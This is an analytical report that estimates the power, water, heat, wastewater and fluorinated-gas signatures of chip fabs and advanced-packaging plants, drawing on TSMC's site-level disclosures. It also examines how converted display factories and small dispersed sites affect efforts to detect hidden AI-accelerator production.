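SK hynix's leaflet gives no electricity figure for West Lafayette, and companies rarely publish one for a single packaging plant. But TSMC publishes greenhouse-gas emissions by site, which can be converted into estimates of electricity use. DNV's verification statement (2025), an auditor's check of TSMC's 2024 emissions, lists 33 sites in Taiwan. For each site, it separates direct emissions, such as gases escaping from the plant, from emissions released by power stations to generate the electricity the plant bought.

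The statement uses a factor of 0.494 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for Taiwan's grid. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. For Advanced Backend Fab 3, which had 201,344 tonnes of purchased-power emissions, the conversion is

201,344,000 kg ÷ 0.494 kg/kWh ≈ 407.6 million kWh

Dividing by the 8,784 hours in 2024, a leap year, gives an average of 46 megawatts.

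This estimate is slightly too low because the emissions appear to leave out renewable electricity. Converting the emissions from all 33 sites to electricity gives 22,100 gigawatt-hours, close to the 21,940 gigawatt-hours of non-renewable electricity that TSMC reports for 2024. TCAN, a Taiwanese climate campaign group, estimates that renewables supplied 6.2% of the electricity at TSMC's Taiwan fabs that year. Dividing by 0.938 corrects for this if every site had the same share of renewables, which may not be true.

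| Site | Kind | Purchased-power emissions, tonnes | Average power, MW | Corrected for renewables, MW | Direct emissions as a share of power emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Backend Fab 3 | Packaging | 201,344 | 46 | 49 | 7% |
| Advanced Backend Fab 6 | Packaging | 181,299 | 42 | 45 | 7% |
| Advanced Backend Fab 2 | Packaging | 90,688 | 21 | 22 | 25% |
| Advanced Backend Fab 6B | Packaging | 78,381 | 18 | 19 | 5% |
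| Advanced Backend Fab 5 | Packaging | 49,386 | 11 | 12 | 4% |
| Advanced Backend Fab 2, second phase | Packaging | 39,295 | 9 | 10 | 3% |
| Fab 18, average of eight phases | Leading-edge logic | 429,414 | 99 | 106 | 12% |
| Fab 20, first phase | Leading-edge logic, being equipped | 196,778 | 45 | 48 | 6% |
| Fab 6 | Older logic | 192,652 | 44 | 47 | 54% |

Together, the six packaging sites drew about 157 megawatts, as much as one and a half phases of Fab 18. Each phase of Fab 18 drew between 89 and 138 megawatts after the correction, more than the largest packaging site. NIST's estimate of 119 megawatts for Arizona, which it derived from Fab 18, is within that range.

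A load well above 50 megawatts at one of TSMC's single-phase sites would suggest a logic fab, but a lower load could come from either a fab or a packaging plant. Fab 20, which was only starting to receive tools in 2024, and Fab 6, which processes smaller wafers for older kinds of chip, each drew about as much power as Advanced Backend Fab 3, a packaging plant.

Comparing direct emissions with purchased power helps to separate some of these. The direct share is 3% to 7% at five of the six packaging sites and 9% to 14% at the eight phases of Fab 18, probably because logic fabs etch and clean with more fluorinated gas. Fab 6 is much higher, at 54%. Advanced Backend Fab 2, at 25%, looks more like an old logic fab than a packaging plant, and Fab 20 falls among the packaging sites. The share could support other evidence about a plant, but it would misclassify at least two of the sites in the table.

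The method also depends on the right emissions factor. TSMC used 0.474 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for Taiwan in its 2025 accounts, so applying the previous year's factor would make every site there look 4% smaller. Errors can be much larger outside Taiwan. NIST estimated that the three Arizona phases would cause 2.06 million tonnes of emissions a year on ordinary grid power, which implies about 0.66 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Applying TSMC's 2025 factor for Arizona, 0.320, to NIST's tonnage would give 735 megawatts instead of the planned 356.

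Purchased-power emissions cannot be used to estimate activity at TSMC's overseas sites. TSMC's *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies* lists them as zero for Arizona, Nanjing and the company's other foreign fabs, because TSMC covers all their electricity with renewable energy or certificates. A plant can therefore draw a hundred megawatts and have no reported emissions from purchased power. The list of sites is still informative. The accounts for 2025 include the first phases of Advanced Backend Fabs 7 and 8 for the first time, which suggests that both had started to use significant amounts of power.

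### Loads per thousand wafers a month

Applying these figures to the reference case gives rough results. An observer has to divide them by output, which companies disclose even less often than electricity use.

If each phase of a logic fab makes 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, as assumed earlier, its power demand is 3 to 10 megawatts per thousand wafers of monthly output. The low end comes from the phase of Fab 18 with the lowest power demand, and the high end from the plan for Kaohsiung. The figure for the Arizona plan is close to 5 megawatts.

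TSMC's energy use per mask layer provides a check that doesn't depend on plant capacity. The company-wide average ranged from about 26 to 41 kilowatt-hours between 2021 and 2025. Assuming a leading-edge wafer has 80 mask layers, which is plausible, making one takes 2,100 to 3,300 kilowatt-hours. A fab would then draw an average of 2.8 to 4.5 megawatts for every thousand wafers it makes a month. A somewhat higher figure for the newest fabs makes sense, because the company-wide average includes older processes.

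Estimates for packaging range more widely, from about 0.5 to 2.9 megawatts per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. The low estimate comes from Advanced Backend Fab 6, which drew 45 megawatts and has an announced capacity of about 83,000 wafers a month. It is probably too low for CoWoS, because the capacity figure includes simpler packaging and the plant may not have been full. The high estimate comes from dividing the 157 megawatts drawn by all six packaging sites by TSMC's average CoWoS capacity in 2025, about 54,000 wafers a month by Epoch AI's figures. It is probably too high, because the sites also did a lot of other work.

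Estimating from floor area gives a slightly higher figure. *Alliance for Water Stewardship Audit Report* (Huang, 2022), an earlier audit of Advanced Backend Fab 3, gives the plant's area as 44,670 square metres. At 49 megawatts, the plant uses 1.1 kilowatts per square metre, about half the density of the Arizona plan if each Arizona phase has as much cleanroom as a phase of Fab 22. Amkor's original plan has 3,200 square metres per thousand wafers, so 1.1 kilowatts per square metre gives 3.5 megawatts per thousand wafers.

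The estimate for stacking is based only on SK hynix's claim that stacking takes a fifth or a tenth as many process steps as front-end work. Applying those fractions to the logic figures gives 0.3 to 2 megawatts per thousand wafers. This is the weakest estimate, because the number of steps is only a rough guide to electricity use and memory fabs may not match logic fabs.

The water estimates use similar methods. For logic, the low figure assumes that 35% of the Arizona water is fresh, and the high figure assumes that all of it is. For packaging, the low figure is Longtan's 1,675 litres per wafer. The high figure comes from dividing the 8,500 cubic metres a day in the plant's approved water plan by the plant's floor area, then applying Amkor's ratio.

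| Plant | Power per thousand wafers a month, MW | Reference case, MW | Water per thousand wafers a month, m³ a day | Reference case, m³ a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | 5 (3–10) | 20 (12–40) | 210–900 | 800–3,500 |
| Packaging plant | 1.5 (0.5–3.5) | 11 (4–25) | 55–610 | 400–4,300 |
| Stacking plant | 1 (0.3–2) | 22 (7–45) | 20–180 | 450–4,000 |

These ranges cover only the load per wafer. Uncertainty about how many wafers the reference case needs would widen them further.

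The packaging plant probably uses about half as much power as the logic fab, even though it handles more wafers and needs more cleanroom space. The ranges overlap, so the packaging plant might use more. At 100,000 accelerators a year, its load would fall towards 1 megawatt, which many ordinary factories use, but air handling would keep the load from falling in proportion to output.

Working backwards from electrical load to output is much less precise. A packaging plant that draws 20 megawatts could be processing between 5,700 and 40,000 wafers a month, enough for 0.8 to 5.6 million of the reference accelerators a year. Estimates from water use are also imprecise. If Advanced Backend Fab 3 had used its full allowance of 8,500 cubic metres a day at 1,675 litres per wafer, it would have processed about 154,000 wafers a month, more than most estimates of TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity in 2026.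 The plant must have used much less than its allowance, done simpler work on most of its wafers, or both.

Water use per wafer also changes over time. At Longtan it rose by 8% between 2023 and 2024 because AI work made up a larger share of production, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship audit. TSMC reports bigger changes at its logic fabs, where water use per mask layer fell by 65% at Fab 14B and rose by 51% at Fab 14's seventh phase, relative to each site's base year. A water-use ratio from one plant can therefore be badly wrong for another, even within the same company.

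### Heat and cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a plant uses ends up as heat, but little of that heat escapes through the roof. Suppose the air is 22°C inside and 5°C outside, and each square metre of insulated roof lets through 0.3 watts per degree of temperature difference. About 5 watts per square metre then reach the roof's surface, enough to warm it by roughly a quarter of a degree. A cleanroom also stays at the same temperature whether its machines are running or idle, so even a perfect measurement of the roof's temperature wouldn't distinguish the two.

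Pipes carry the heat to cooling towers, which get rid of it mainly by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C takes 2.43 megajoules, so the water loss gives a rough measure of the heat:

heat in megawatts ≈ 0.028 × cubic metres evaporated per day

In the Arizona plan, the first phase takes in 3,600 cubic metres more water a day than it discharges. If all of that water evaporates, it carries away 102 megawatts of heat, which is fairly close to the phase's 119 megawatts of electricity. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because NIST's discharge figure is 80% of the intake for every phase, which suggests a planning rule rather than separate calculations. With real meter readings, the same calculation could be a useful check on a plant's power use.

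The power and water estimates for packaging are hard to reconcile. At the middle power estimate of 1.5 megawatts per thousand wafers, cooling alone would evaporate about 53 cubic metres of water a day, nearly all of the 55 in the low water estimate, which comes from Longtan. A plant doing mostly CoWoS-class work therefore probably needs either less power than the middle estimate or more water than the low one.

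Cooling towers are hard to monitor by satellite because they are small. Suppose the reference packaging plant has 200 square metres of towers that look 10°C warmer than their surroundings. A reading from Landsat's thermal sensor covers 10,000 square metres, so the towers would fill 2% of it and raise the average by 0.2°C. The sensor can register a change of about 0.1°C, but estimates of ground temperature are often wrong by a degree or two, and sunlight on a car park can have a larger effect than the towers. A phase of Fab 18 with ten times the tower area would raise the reading by about 2°C, which an analyst might detect by averaging many images.

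A commercial sensor with a resolution of 3.5 metres would do much better. The cooling towers at the packaging plant would cover about 16 pixels, each showing most of the 10-degree difference. That should be enough to tell whether the towers were running, but not how many wafers the plant was processing. Cooling demand also rises in hot weather, so the observer would need to compare images taken in similar weather.

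Analysts have used thermal images and vapour plumes to judge whether power stations and nuclear reactors are operating. These are easier to judge than chip plants, because a reactor or a coal plant releases hundreds or thousands of megawatts of heat and goes nearly cold when it stops. A chip plant may keep its cleanroom, and therefore its cooling towers, running after production stops. Published tests of these methods at chip plants are hard to find.

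### Power lines, grid data and the comparison with data centres

An observer can count cooling-tower fans and transformers in sharp optical images and estimate the capacity of each. The total is an upper limit on the plant's load, and the actual load may be much lower because owners usually install spares. For example, a site with three 60-megawatt transformers might be designed to keep working with two, and might draw only 70 megawatts. A load of 100 megawatts generally needs high-voltage lines and a substation too large to hide, but the reference packaging plant's 11 megawatts may need only buried cables and transformers in an ordinary electrical building.

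National electricity data aren't precise enough to help much. The reference packaging plant would account for 0.03% of Taiwan's peak demand of around 40 gigawatts, and a plant the size of an Arizona phase would account for 0.3%. Normal changes in the weather would alter demand by more than either amount. Readings from the local substation would be far more useful, since they could show when the load first rose as machines arrived, how steady it became, and whether it ever fell.

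The power company has these records, and in Taiwan they are already detailed. TSMC takes part in a programme that matches its fabs' demand with renewable supply every 15 minutes. But an outsider would need the company or the state to share the readings, and a state that wanted to hide a plant would have no reason to do so. If the readings were shared, inspectors could compare a plant's load with its declared output.

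Data centres offer a partial model for estimating a plant's activity from its outdoor equipment. Epoch AI estimates data centres' power from sources that include satellite images of their cooling equipment. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Estimating power from cooling equipment should also work for chip plants, although part of their cooling capacity serves the cleanroom rather than the machines.

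Analysts who know which model of accelerator a data centre uses can estimate how many it holds by dividing the total load by the load per chip, because each accelerator draws a fairly well-known amount of power. They can't estimate a packaging plant's output from its load in the same way, because the energy per wafer may vary sevenfold and the same machines can package phone chips.

A million Rubins running at full power would draw 2.3 gigawatts. By the middle estimates, the three plants that packaged them, made their processors and stacked their memory would use about 53 megawatts in total, not counting the memory fab. A year's production of accelerators is therefore much easier to detect in use than while it is being made.

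### Wastewater

Wastewater can help show what kind of work a plant does. In 2024, discharge from Advanced Backend Fab 3 contained 0.06 milligrams of copper per litre, 12.16 of ammonia nitrogen and 0.48 of TMAH, a chemical that develops patterns in lithography, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship audit. The plant's short-term targets cover these substances and organic matter but not fluoride. This fits the earlier suggestion that copper with little fluoride indicates packaging. TMAH clearly doesn't indicate a logic fab, since this packaging plant discharges it too.

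Laboratories can measure copper at concentrations far below 0.06 milligrams per litre, so detection is not the main limit. But at that concentration, the plant would release only about 290 grams of copper a day at most, based on the wastewater treatment capacity of 4,867 cubic metres a day that Huang gives.

The wastewater then goes to a shared treatment works that can handle 25,305 cubic metres a day, where it mixes with discharge from other factories. If the other factories' discharge contained no copper, mixing would reduce the concentration to about 0.012 milligrams per litre before further treatment. AU Optronics, a display maker, and Unimicron, a circuit board maker, operate in the same catchment, so a sample taken downstream could contain copper and developer from several factories. An observer would need access to TSMC's own outlet to know which came from packaging.

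An observer can also infer little about output from concentrations. The auditors found no specific trend in copper, ammonia, TMAH or organic matter at Longtan from 2017 to 2024, while the plant's capacity grew. Better treatment can lower a concentration even as production rises. For instance, the plant extracts copper sulphate from its wastewater, and a new filter reduced TMAH by 1.3 parts per million.

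The volume of wastewater should follow output more closely, and the plant's intake and discharge both increased as it expanded. TSMC reports its water balance to the science park every month. These reports would be good evidence for an inspector, but a satellite can't measure the flow in a buried pipe. City water bills can also mislead when a plant has another supply. In Kaohsiung, for example, officials promised to supply TSMC's fabs entirely with recycled water.

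### Fluorinated gases

Chip plants use fluorinated gases to etch patterns and clean machines. Some of these gases are rare in nature and last for thousands of years in the air, which makes them attractive as signs of production. TSMC mentions using carbon tetrafluoride for etching and nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning after deposition. Etching deep holes for silicon interposers also typically uses fluorinated gases, so some packaging plants should release them too.

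Planning documents can greatly overstate a plant's emissions. NIST put direct emissions from the Arizona site at about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 530,000 for each phase. The phases of Fab 18, the model for Arizona, averaged only 50,000 tonnes in 2024. NIST's total may describe emissions before treatment. That would explain a tenfold difference, because NIST expected TSMC's equipment to destroy at least 90% of the fluorinated gases. In 2025 TSMC reported 28,793 tonnes for Arizona.

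Fluorinated gases make up about 62% of TSMC's direct emissions. If the share were the same at Advanced Backend Fab 3 and all of the gas were carbon tetrafluoride, which warms the climate 6,630 times as much as carbon dioxide per tonne, the plant would release 1.3 tonnes of it a year. An instrument near the plant would then have to detect a release of 0.04 grams a second.

For a steady wind, the highest concentration at ground level is roughly

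*C* = *Q* / (π *u* σ<sub>y</sub> σ<sub>z</sub>)

where *Q* is the rate of release, *u* is the wind speed, and σ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. The table assumes a wind of 5 metres a second and average mixing of the air, with spreads of 70 and 32 metres after one kilometre and 550 and 135 metres after ten. It scales the reference packaging plant from Advanced Backend Fab 3 by power use.

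| Plant | Added gas 1 km downwind, parts per trillion | Added gas 10 km downwind, parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, average phase | 1,200 | 35 |
| Advanced Backend Fab 3 | 330 | 10 |
| Reference packaging plant | 70 | 2 |

Clean air contains about 90 parts per trillion of carbon tetrafluoride, and the best laboratory instruments can measure a change of about 1 part per trillion. A sampler a kilometre downwind could detect even the reference packaging plant. At ten kilometres the signal would be marginal, and an instrument would record it only when the wind blew towards it from the plant. The figures for packaging are probably too high, because the 62% figure comes from a company that mostly runs logic fabs, and a packaging plant's direct emissions may come largely from burning natural gas.

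This method needs instruments on the ground or in an aircraft, because satellites that map methane leaks are not designed to find such small plumes of fluorinated gas. Scientists use a monitoring station at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, to estimate emissions of these gases from parts of East Asia. Those estimates cover regions with many chip, display and aluminium plants, so picking out one factory would require samplers much closer to it.

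Detecting fluorinated gases would also leave the plant's type uncertain, because display factories and older fabs release some of the same compounds. Output would be uncertain too, because gas treatment can change emissions even if production doesn't change. TSMC destroyed 96% of its fluorinated gases in 2025. A plant that raised its destruction rate from 90% to 96% would cut these emissions by 60% while making the same number of wafers.

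## Finding packaging lines in converted buildings

Measurements of heat, power and water help only an observer who already knows which building to watch. A producer that refits an old factory doesn't have to clear land or put up a frame, and the factory may already have cooling towers, scrubbers and a substation. The observer therefore has to notice that one building among many has a new purpose. Since 2024, companies in Taiwan have openly bought several old factories to refit, which makes it possible to check how much an outsider could have seen.

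### From display factory to Advanced Backend Fab 8

Innolux, a Taiwanese maker of flat-panel displays, closed its Plant 4 in Tainan at the end of 2023, and its board approved a sale at the end of July 2024. TSMC became the preferred bidder by offering over 20% more than the minimum price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Invests 850 Billion KRW to Acquire Innolux Factory Under Foxconn*. On August 15, TSMC announced that it had signed a contract to buy the plant for NT$17.14 billion (US$531 million).

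Evertiq's *TSMC acquires Innolux's 5.5G factory in Tainan* gives the building space listed for the plant in TSMC's filing as about 317,444 square metres, while TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives just over 96,000. The smaller figure is almost certainly a unit error, because Taiwanese property records use the ping, about 3.3 square metres, and 317,444 square metres is about 96,000 ping.

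According to the Taipei Times, TSMC mentioned only future operations in its filing and did not explain whether it would expand CoWoS or build a line for packaging on panels. Most of the later detail comes from press reports that cite suppliers.

TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024), citing the China Times, said that suppliers would deliver equipment from April 2025 and that production would start in the second half of that year. By October 2024, TSMC was asking suppliers to hurry, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC accelerates Fab AP8 project for CoWoS advanced packaging*. TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) reported an inauguration on April 2, 2025. Equipment was only due to start arriving that month, so the ceremony probably marked its arrival rather than the start of production.

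The date of first production is less certain. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025. TSMC's emissions accounts for 2025 include the plant for the first time, which fits that forecast but doesn't prove it.

If the forecast was right, TSMC needed about 16 months from contract to first production, including less than eight months to empty and prepare the building. Chiayi's Plant 2, which TSMC built from the ground up, took up to 24 months, so the conversion may have saved around eight months. TSMC also avoided a lengthy environmental assessment, which was its main reason for buying the plant, according to the China Times' sources. Observers therefore had no public assessment to read and no outdoor stages of construction to watch.

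### What an observer could have noticed in Tainan

TSMC bought the plant's facilities along with its buildings, and the China Times reported that the plant needed only internal modifications. TSMC probably kept the structure, the power and water connections and much of the air handling, but it replaced the production machines. Yaxiang, a cleanroom contractor, confirmed an order to dismantle the old plant's interior, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*. Yaxiang said the building had three storeys and that planning, quotation and dismantling were under way at the same time. Suppliers expected TSMC to install about 2,000 machines by the end of 2025.

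Delivering those 2,000 machines in the 275 days from April to December would take roughly seven lorries a day if each machine needed one load, or 22 if each needed three, as TSMC's Arizona plans suggest. The display machines would have left by lorry in the months before. Each satellite image shows only an instant, so satellites would catch few of these lorries, and a science park full of factories has many others.

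A break in activity would have been easier to notice. The display line stopped at the end of 2023, so the cooling towers should have run at a low level through 2024 and picked up again as the new machines started in 2025. Sharp thermal images of the site from both years might have shown the change. Many conversions also need new exhaust stacks or gas tanks, although press accounts of this one mention only indoor work.

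None of this would have revealed the product, which even reporters with sources among TSMC's suppliers described differently over time. Before the sale, the Asia Business Daily expected research and production of chips below 3 nanometres alongside packaging. In December 2024, TrendForce expected CoWoS, SoIC, optical components and panel-level packaging. Taiwan News reported in 2025 that TSMC's packaging work would centre on SoIC. By January 2026, according to TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026), TSMC planned a second plant at the site and would use both for CoWoS.

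### How much building a violator would need

TrendForce's supply-chain sources estimated that the floor area in Tainan could support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post and so a weaker source, projected that CoWoS capacity there would pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. The China Times also claimed the plant would have nine times the capacity of Advanced Backend Fab 6. Nine times Fab 6's announced total would be about 750,000 wafers a month, so the comparison must rest on some narrower measure.

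Dividing the building space by the estimated capacity gives 6,300 to 7,900 square metres of building per thousand wafers a month. That is about twice the 3,200 square metres of cleanroom in Amkor's original plan, which makes sense if offices, corridors and equipment rooms take up half the building or slightly more.

At this ratio, the reference packaging plant, at 7,100 wafers a month, would need a building of about 45,000 to 56,000 square metres, roughly a sixth the size of the Tainan plant. A plant for 100,000 accelerators a year would need about 5,000 square metres. The reference stacking plant, with an estimated 71,000 square metres of cleanroom, would need a building of 140,000 to 180,000 square metres.

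Of the four buildings below, all sold in Taiwan since 2024, only the AUO Crystal plant is too small for the reference packaging plant:

| Building | Buyer | Date of deal | Building or plant area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolux Plant 4, Tainan | TSMC | August 2024 | 317,444 m² |
| AUO colour-filter plant, Tainan | Micron | August 2024 | 146,033 m² |
| AUO Crystal plant, Taichung | Micron | August 2024 | 32,500 m² |
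| AUO factory building, Tainan | Siliconware Precision Industries | April 2026 | 92,848 m² |

AUO (AU Optronics) is a display maker, and AUO Crystal is its solar subsidiary. Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) is a packaging company owned by ASE, a larger Taiwanese packaging and testing firm. The areas come from LEDinside's *AUO to sell 2 plants to Micron Taiwan for NT$8.1 billion* and from AUO's filing, which Washinmura's *AU Optronics Announces Disposal of Nanke Factory Building and Associated Facilities* (2026) reproduces. The filing describes the sale to SPIL in detail, including both appraisers' valuations, but not what SPIL will do there.

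### One kind of building, many uses

Micron's purchases show how easily outsiders can misjudge what a building will be used for. Before the deal, Focus Taiwan expected Micron to use AUO's plants in Tainan for advanced packaging and testing, and the next day a TrendForce headline, *Micron to Acquire AUO Plants in Taiwan for HBM Expansion* (2024), linked them to HBM. But Micron said in a statement, reported in the Taipei Times (2024), that it would convert the Tainan factory to test wafers to support its DRAM plants in Taichung and Taoyuan. Han and Tai, in *Micron's Taiwan land acquisition shifts focus from HBM to DRAM support*, treated this as a surprise.

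Micron does seem to test memory in Tainan. In March 2026, TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Liberty Times, listed a testing site there among Micron's facilities. Some of the DRAM wafers tested there may still end up in HBM. But the use Micron confirmed is testing, and a plant that tests memory could look much like one that stacks it.

The planned use of AUO's Huaya plant in Taoyuan changed in 2026 without any building work, so an observer watching the building all year would have had no reason to revise an estimate of its purpose. In July the server maker Quanta agreed to buy the plant for NT$19.7 billion and expected to start mass production there in the second half of 2027 (Kuo, 2026, *Quanta buys AUO Taoyuan factory for NT$19.7B to expand AI server capacity*). The deal fell through. AUO found another buyer in about a month and sold the plant to SPIL in November for the same price (DIGITIMES,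 2026, *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元*).

Other old display plants have gone to very different businesses. AUO agreed to sell its C5E plant in Kaohsiung to ASE for NT$6.3 billion (Kuo, 2026, *AUO sells two plants in two days*). It is also selling a factory in Singapore to the data-storage company Western Digital (TrendForce, 2026, *AUO Sells Singapore Plant to Western Digital for NT$8.75B*). Powertech bought an AUO fab in Hsinchu to package chips on panels, and the display maker HannStar leased idle fabs to the server maker Wiwynn (Kuo and Chen, 2026, *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms*).

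TSMC has bought two more of AUO's plants, L7 and L5C. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) reported that TSMC wanted them for packaging, possibly including a panel-based successor to CoWoS. Both plants still make displays. According to EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026), workers expect production to end at L5C in April 2027 and at L7 in September.

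That makes ten display-plant deals with a known taker, counting L7 and L5C separately. Seven plants went to packaging companies or TSMC, and the other three went to memory testing, data storage and servers. A sale is therefore quite a good sign of packaging, at least in Taiwan during a shortage and in a sample drawn mostly from the chip industry's trade press. It is a much weaker sign of CoWoS-class work, which these reports firmly link only to the Innolux plant. Looking for sales would also miss plants that display makers convert themselves. Innolux turned an older display line into a packaging line for power-management and radio chips, and *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs* (Kuo, 2026) describes keeping lines in-house as one of two routes that Taiwan's panel makers are taking.

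### Could leading-edge logic go into an old building?

There appears to be no public case of a company turning a display factory into a leading-edge logic fab. The Asia Business Daily's early report about the Innolux plant came closest, but TSMC put packaging there instead.

Companies upgrade existing chip fabs. According to TrendForce, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported in 2026 that TSMC planned to convert Fab 15A from making 22- and 28-nanometre chips to making 4-nanometre chips. In the United States, NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2024) reviews upgrades within existing factory footprints as a single class that includes both leading-edge fabs and packaging plants. An old logic fab is therefore a more plausible place for hidden logic production than an old display plant.

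Vibration is a large part of the reason why converted buildings suit packaging better than leading-edge chipmaking. Engineers rate floors by how fast they shake. The strictest of the common standards for chipmaking allows about 3 micrometres a second, while a normal workshop floor can move at 800. Display factories have stiff floors because they also use lithography, but their finest lines are usually micrometres wide, so they can tolerate more vibration than leading-edge fabs. Most packaging steps can too. A builder can put a sensitive machine on its own foundation, but adding dozens of foundations inside a finished building is slow.

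Display machines handle large sheets of glass, so the buildings made for them have tall storeys, and a three-storey display plant suits packaging well. It may not suit leading-edge logic, which uses EUV machines that weigh around 180 tonnes each. An upper floor may not carry that weight, and the ground floor may have no basement for the machine's laser.

A large display plant's power connection could probably supply the estimated 20 megawatts or so that the reference logic fab needs. TrendForce gives ample power as one reason for chip companies' interest in these plants. The connection would become a limit for a full-sized fab like one of TSMC's Arizona phases, with an average load of 119 megawatts.

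A determined state could overcome all of these problems, but the work would add visible signs, such as a larger substation, a new gas plant or heavy lifting equipment. A producer content with 7-nanometre chips could avoid EUV and use an older logic fab, where the floors are already suitable. The industry knows most of those fabs, so an observer's list of candidates would be fairly short.

Even a building with the right kind of cleanroom takes time to refit for chipmaking. Micron bought a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker PSMC in March 2026 to make DRAM. The fab already had about 300,000 square feet (28,000 square metres) of cleanroom for 300-millimetre wafers, but Micron expects meaningful shipments only from its 2028 financial year, according to Barchart's *Micron Completes Acquisition of PSMC's Tongluo P5 Site in Taiwan* (2026). That year starts around September 2027, so the refit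 will take at least 18 months. TSMC may have needed less time to turn a display factory into a packaging plant, although meaningful shipments come later than first production.

### How many alarms would be real

The earlier example of 500 factories dealt with identifying finished plants. A search for conversions has a different starting point, a list of existing buildings that *could* hold a packaging line, and the observer looks for signs that one has changed. Every number in this example is an assumption:

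- 300 buildings are large enough and have enough power.
- Two of them contain hidden CoWoS-class lines.
- The observer's methods raise an alarm at 80% of hidden lines (the detection rate).
- They also raise an alarm at 10% of the other buildings (the false-alarm rate).

The observer can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real alarms and 298 × 0.1 = 29.8 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

1.6 / (1.6 + 29.8) ≈ 5%

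Inspectors would have to visit about 31 buildings, and on average they would find 1.6 of the two lines. They would have a 64% chance of finding both lines and a 4% chance of finding neither.

| Change to the assumptions | Inspections | Hidden lines found, on average | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 1,000 candidate buildings | 101 | 1.6 | 2% |
| False-alarm rate of 2% | 8 | 1.6 | 21% |
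| False-alarm rate of 30% | 91 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Detection rate of 50% | 31 | 1.0 | 3% |
| Ten hidden lines | 37 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 3,000 smaller buildings, ten hidden lines, detection rate of 50% | 304 | 5.0 | 2% |

The false-alarm rate affects the inspectors' workload most. Cutting it from 10% to 2% removes three-quarters of their visits, while raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% hardly changes the number.

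A false-alarm rate of 2% would be hard to reach in a busy industry, because honest companies also empty factories, install machines and restart cooling towers. TSMC alone was building 25 fabs and packaging plants in 2026, compared with the usual five or six a year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Nearly all of the display-plant conversions in Taiwan would set off an alarm that correctly detected industrial change but falsely indicated a violation.

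A second, independent source can reduce the number of sites to inspect. If equipment sales records support 70% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, inspections fall from 31 to four, and 27% of them find a packaging line. But the average number of lines found also falls, from 1.6 to 1.1, because the records don't support every real alarm. Inspectors would have to decide whether avoiding 27 visits justifies a greater risk of missing a line.

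One team visiting a building a week would need seven months for 31 inspections. In Tainan, production was expected to start about eight months after the first machines arrived, so a team that began inspecting when they arrived could reach the right building only weeks before the first packages came out. If it visited that building much earlier, it might find an empty room. Inspectors also can't rule out a building permanently, since its owner could convert it the following year.

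### Dividing the work among small sites

A violator could also avoid having one large plant by dividing packaging among several sites, which is normal in the industry. TrendForce describes TSMC packaging plants in Hsinchu, Longtan, Taichung and Zhunan. TSMC also has packaging plants in Tainan and Chiayi, and in Arizona it will buy some packaging from Amkor. In 2026, SPIL bought a former photomask plant in Zhunan for NT$2.8 billion (Han, 2026, *Taiwan Mask sells Zhunan plant to Siliconware Precision Industries for NT$2.8 billion*), a small deal compared with its purchase of Huaya.

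If ten sites split the reference case equally, each would process 710 wafers a month in a building of about 5,000 square metres and draw around a megawatt. Thousands of ordinary factories are that size, so the heat and floor-area methods would lose most of their value.

The main cost of splitting a plant across ten sites is duplicate machinery. At the Tainan plant's ratio of 40 to 50 machines per thousand wafers a month, the reference packaging plant needs roughly 280 to 360 machines. Each of the ten sites would have only 28 to 36, which may not cover every step. The extra cost depends on how fast each kind of machine works. If one machine can process 200 wafers a month, a single plant needs 36 and ten small plants need 40 in total. If it can process 5,000, a single plant needs two and the small plants need ten, one at each site.

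Dividing production among small sites is a far bigger drawback for logic than for packaging. Suppose that each processor wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times and that the machine exposes 150 wafers an hour. The reference logic fab's 3,900 wafers a month then take 520 machine-hours, which one machine could just about handle in a 730-hour month. Ten small fabs sharing that output would need ten EUV machines, each in use about 7% of the time. These machines are among the most expensive and closely watched in the industry, and dividing the fab would add nine purchases that observers might notice.

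Transport would add little for an observer to see. The reference case uses about 22,000 HBM stacks a day, but each weighs roughly a fifth of a gram, so together they weigh about five kilograms before packing. If a finished package weighs 150 grams, the day's output of 2,740 weighs about 410 kilograms, which one van could carry. If one site made interposers and another attached chips, about 237 wafers a day would move between them, which would fit in ten 25-wafer boxes.

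Quality could be a bigger problem for a violator than fuel. Engineers spread over ten sites would find it harder to keep yields at TSMC's level. If yields were 90% instead of 98%, producing the same output would waste another 180,000 good processors and more than 700,000 good HBM stacks a year. The logic fab and the stacking plant would have to make up those losses, which would make those two plants slightly easier to find.

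More sites also give the observer more chances. If the chance of detecting each of *n* sites is *p*, and the sites don't affect one another, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>
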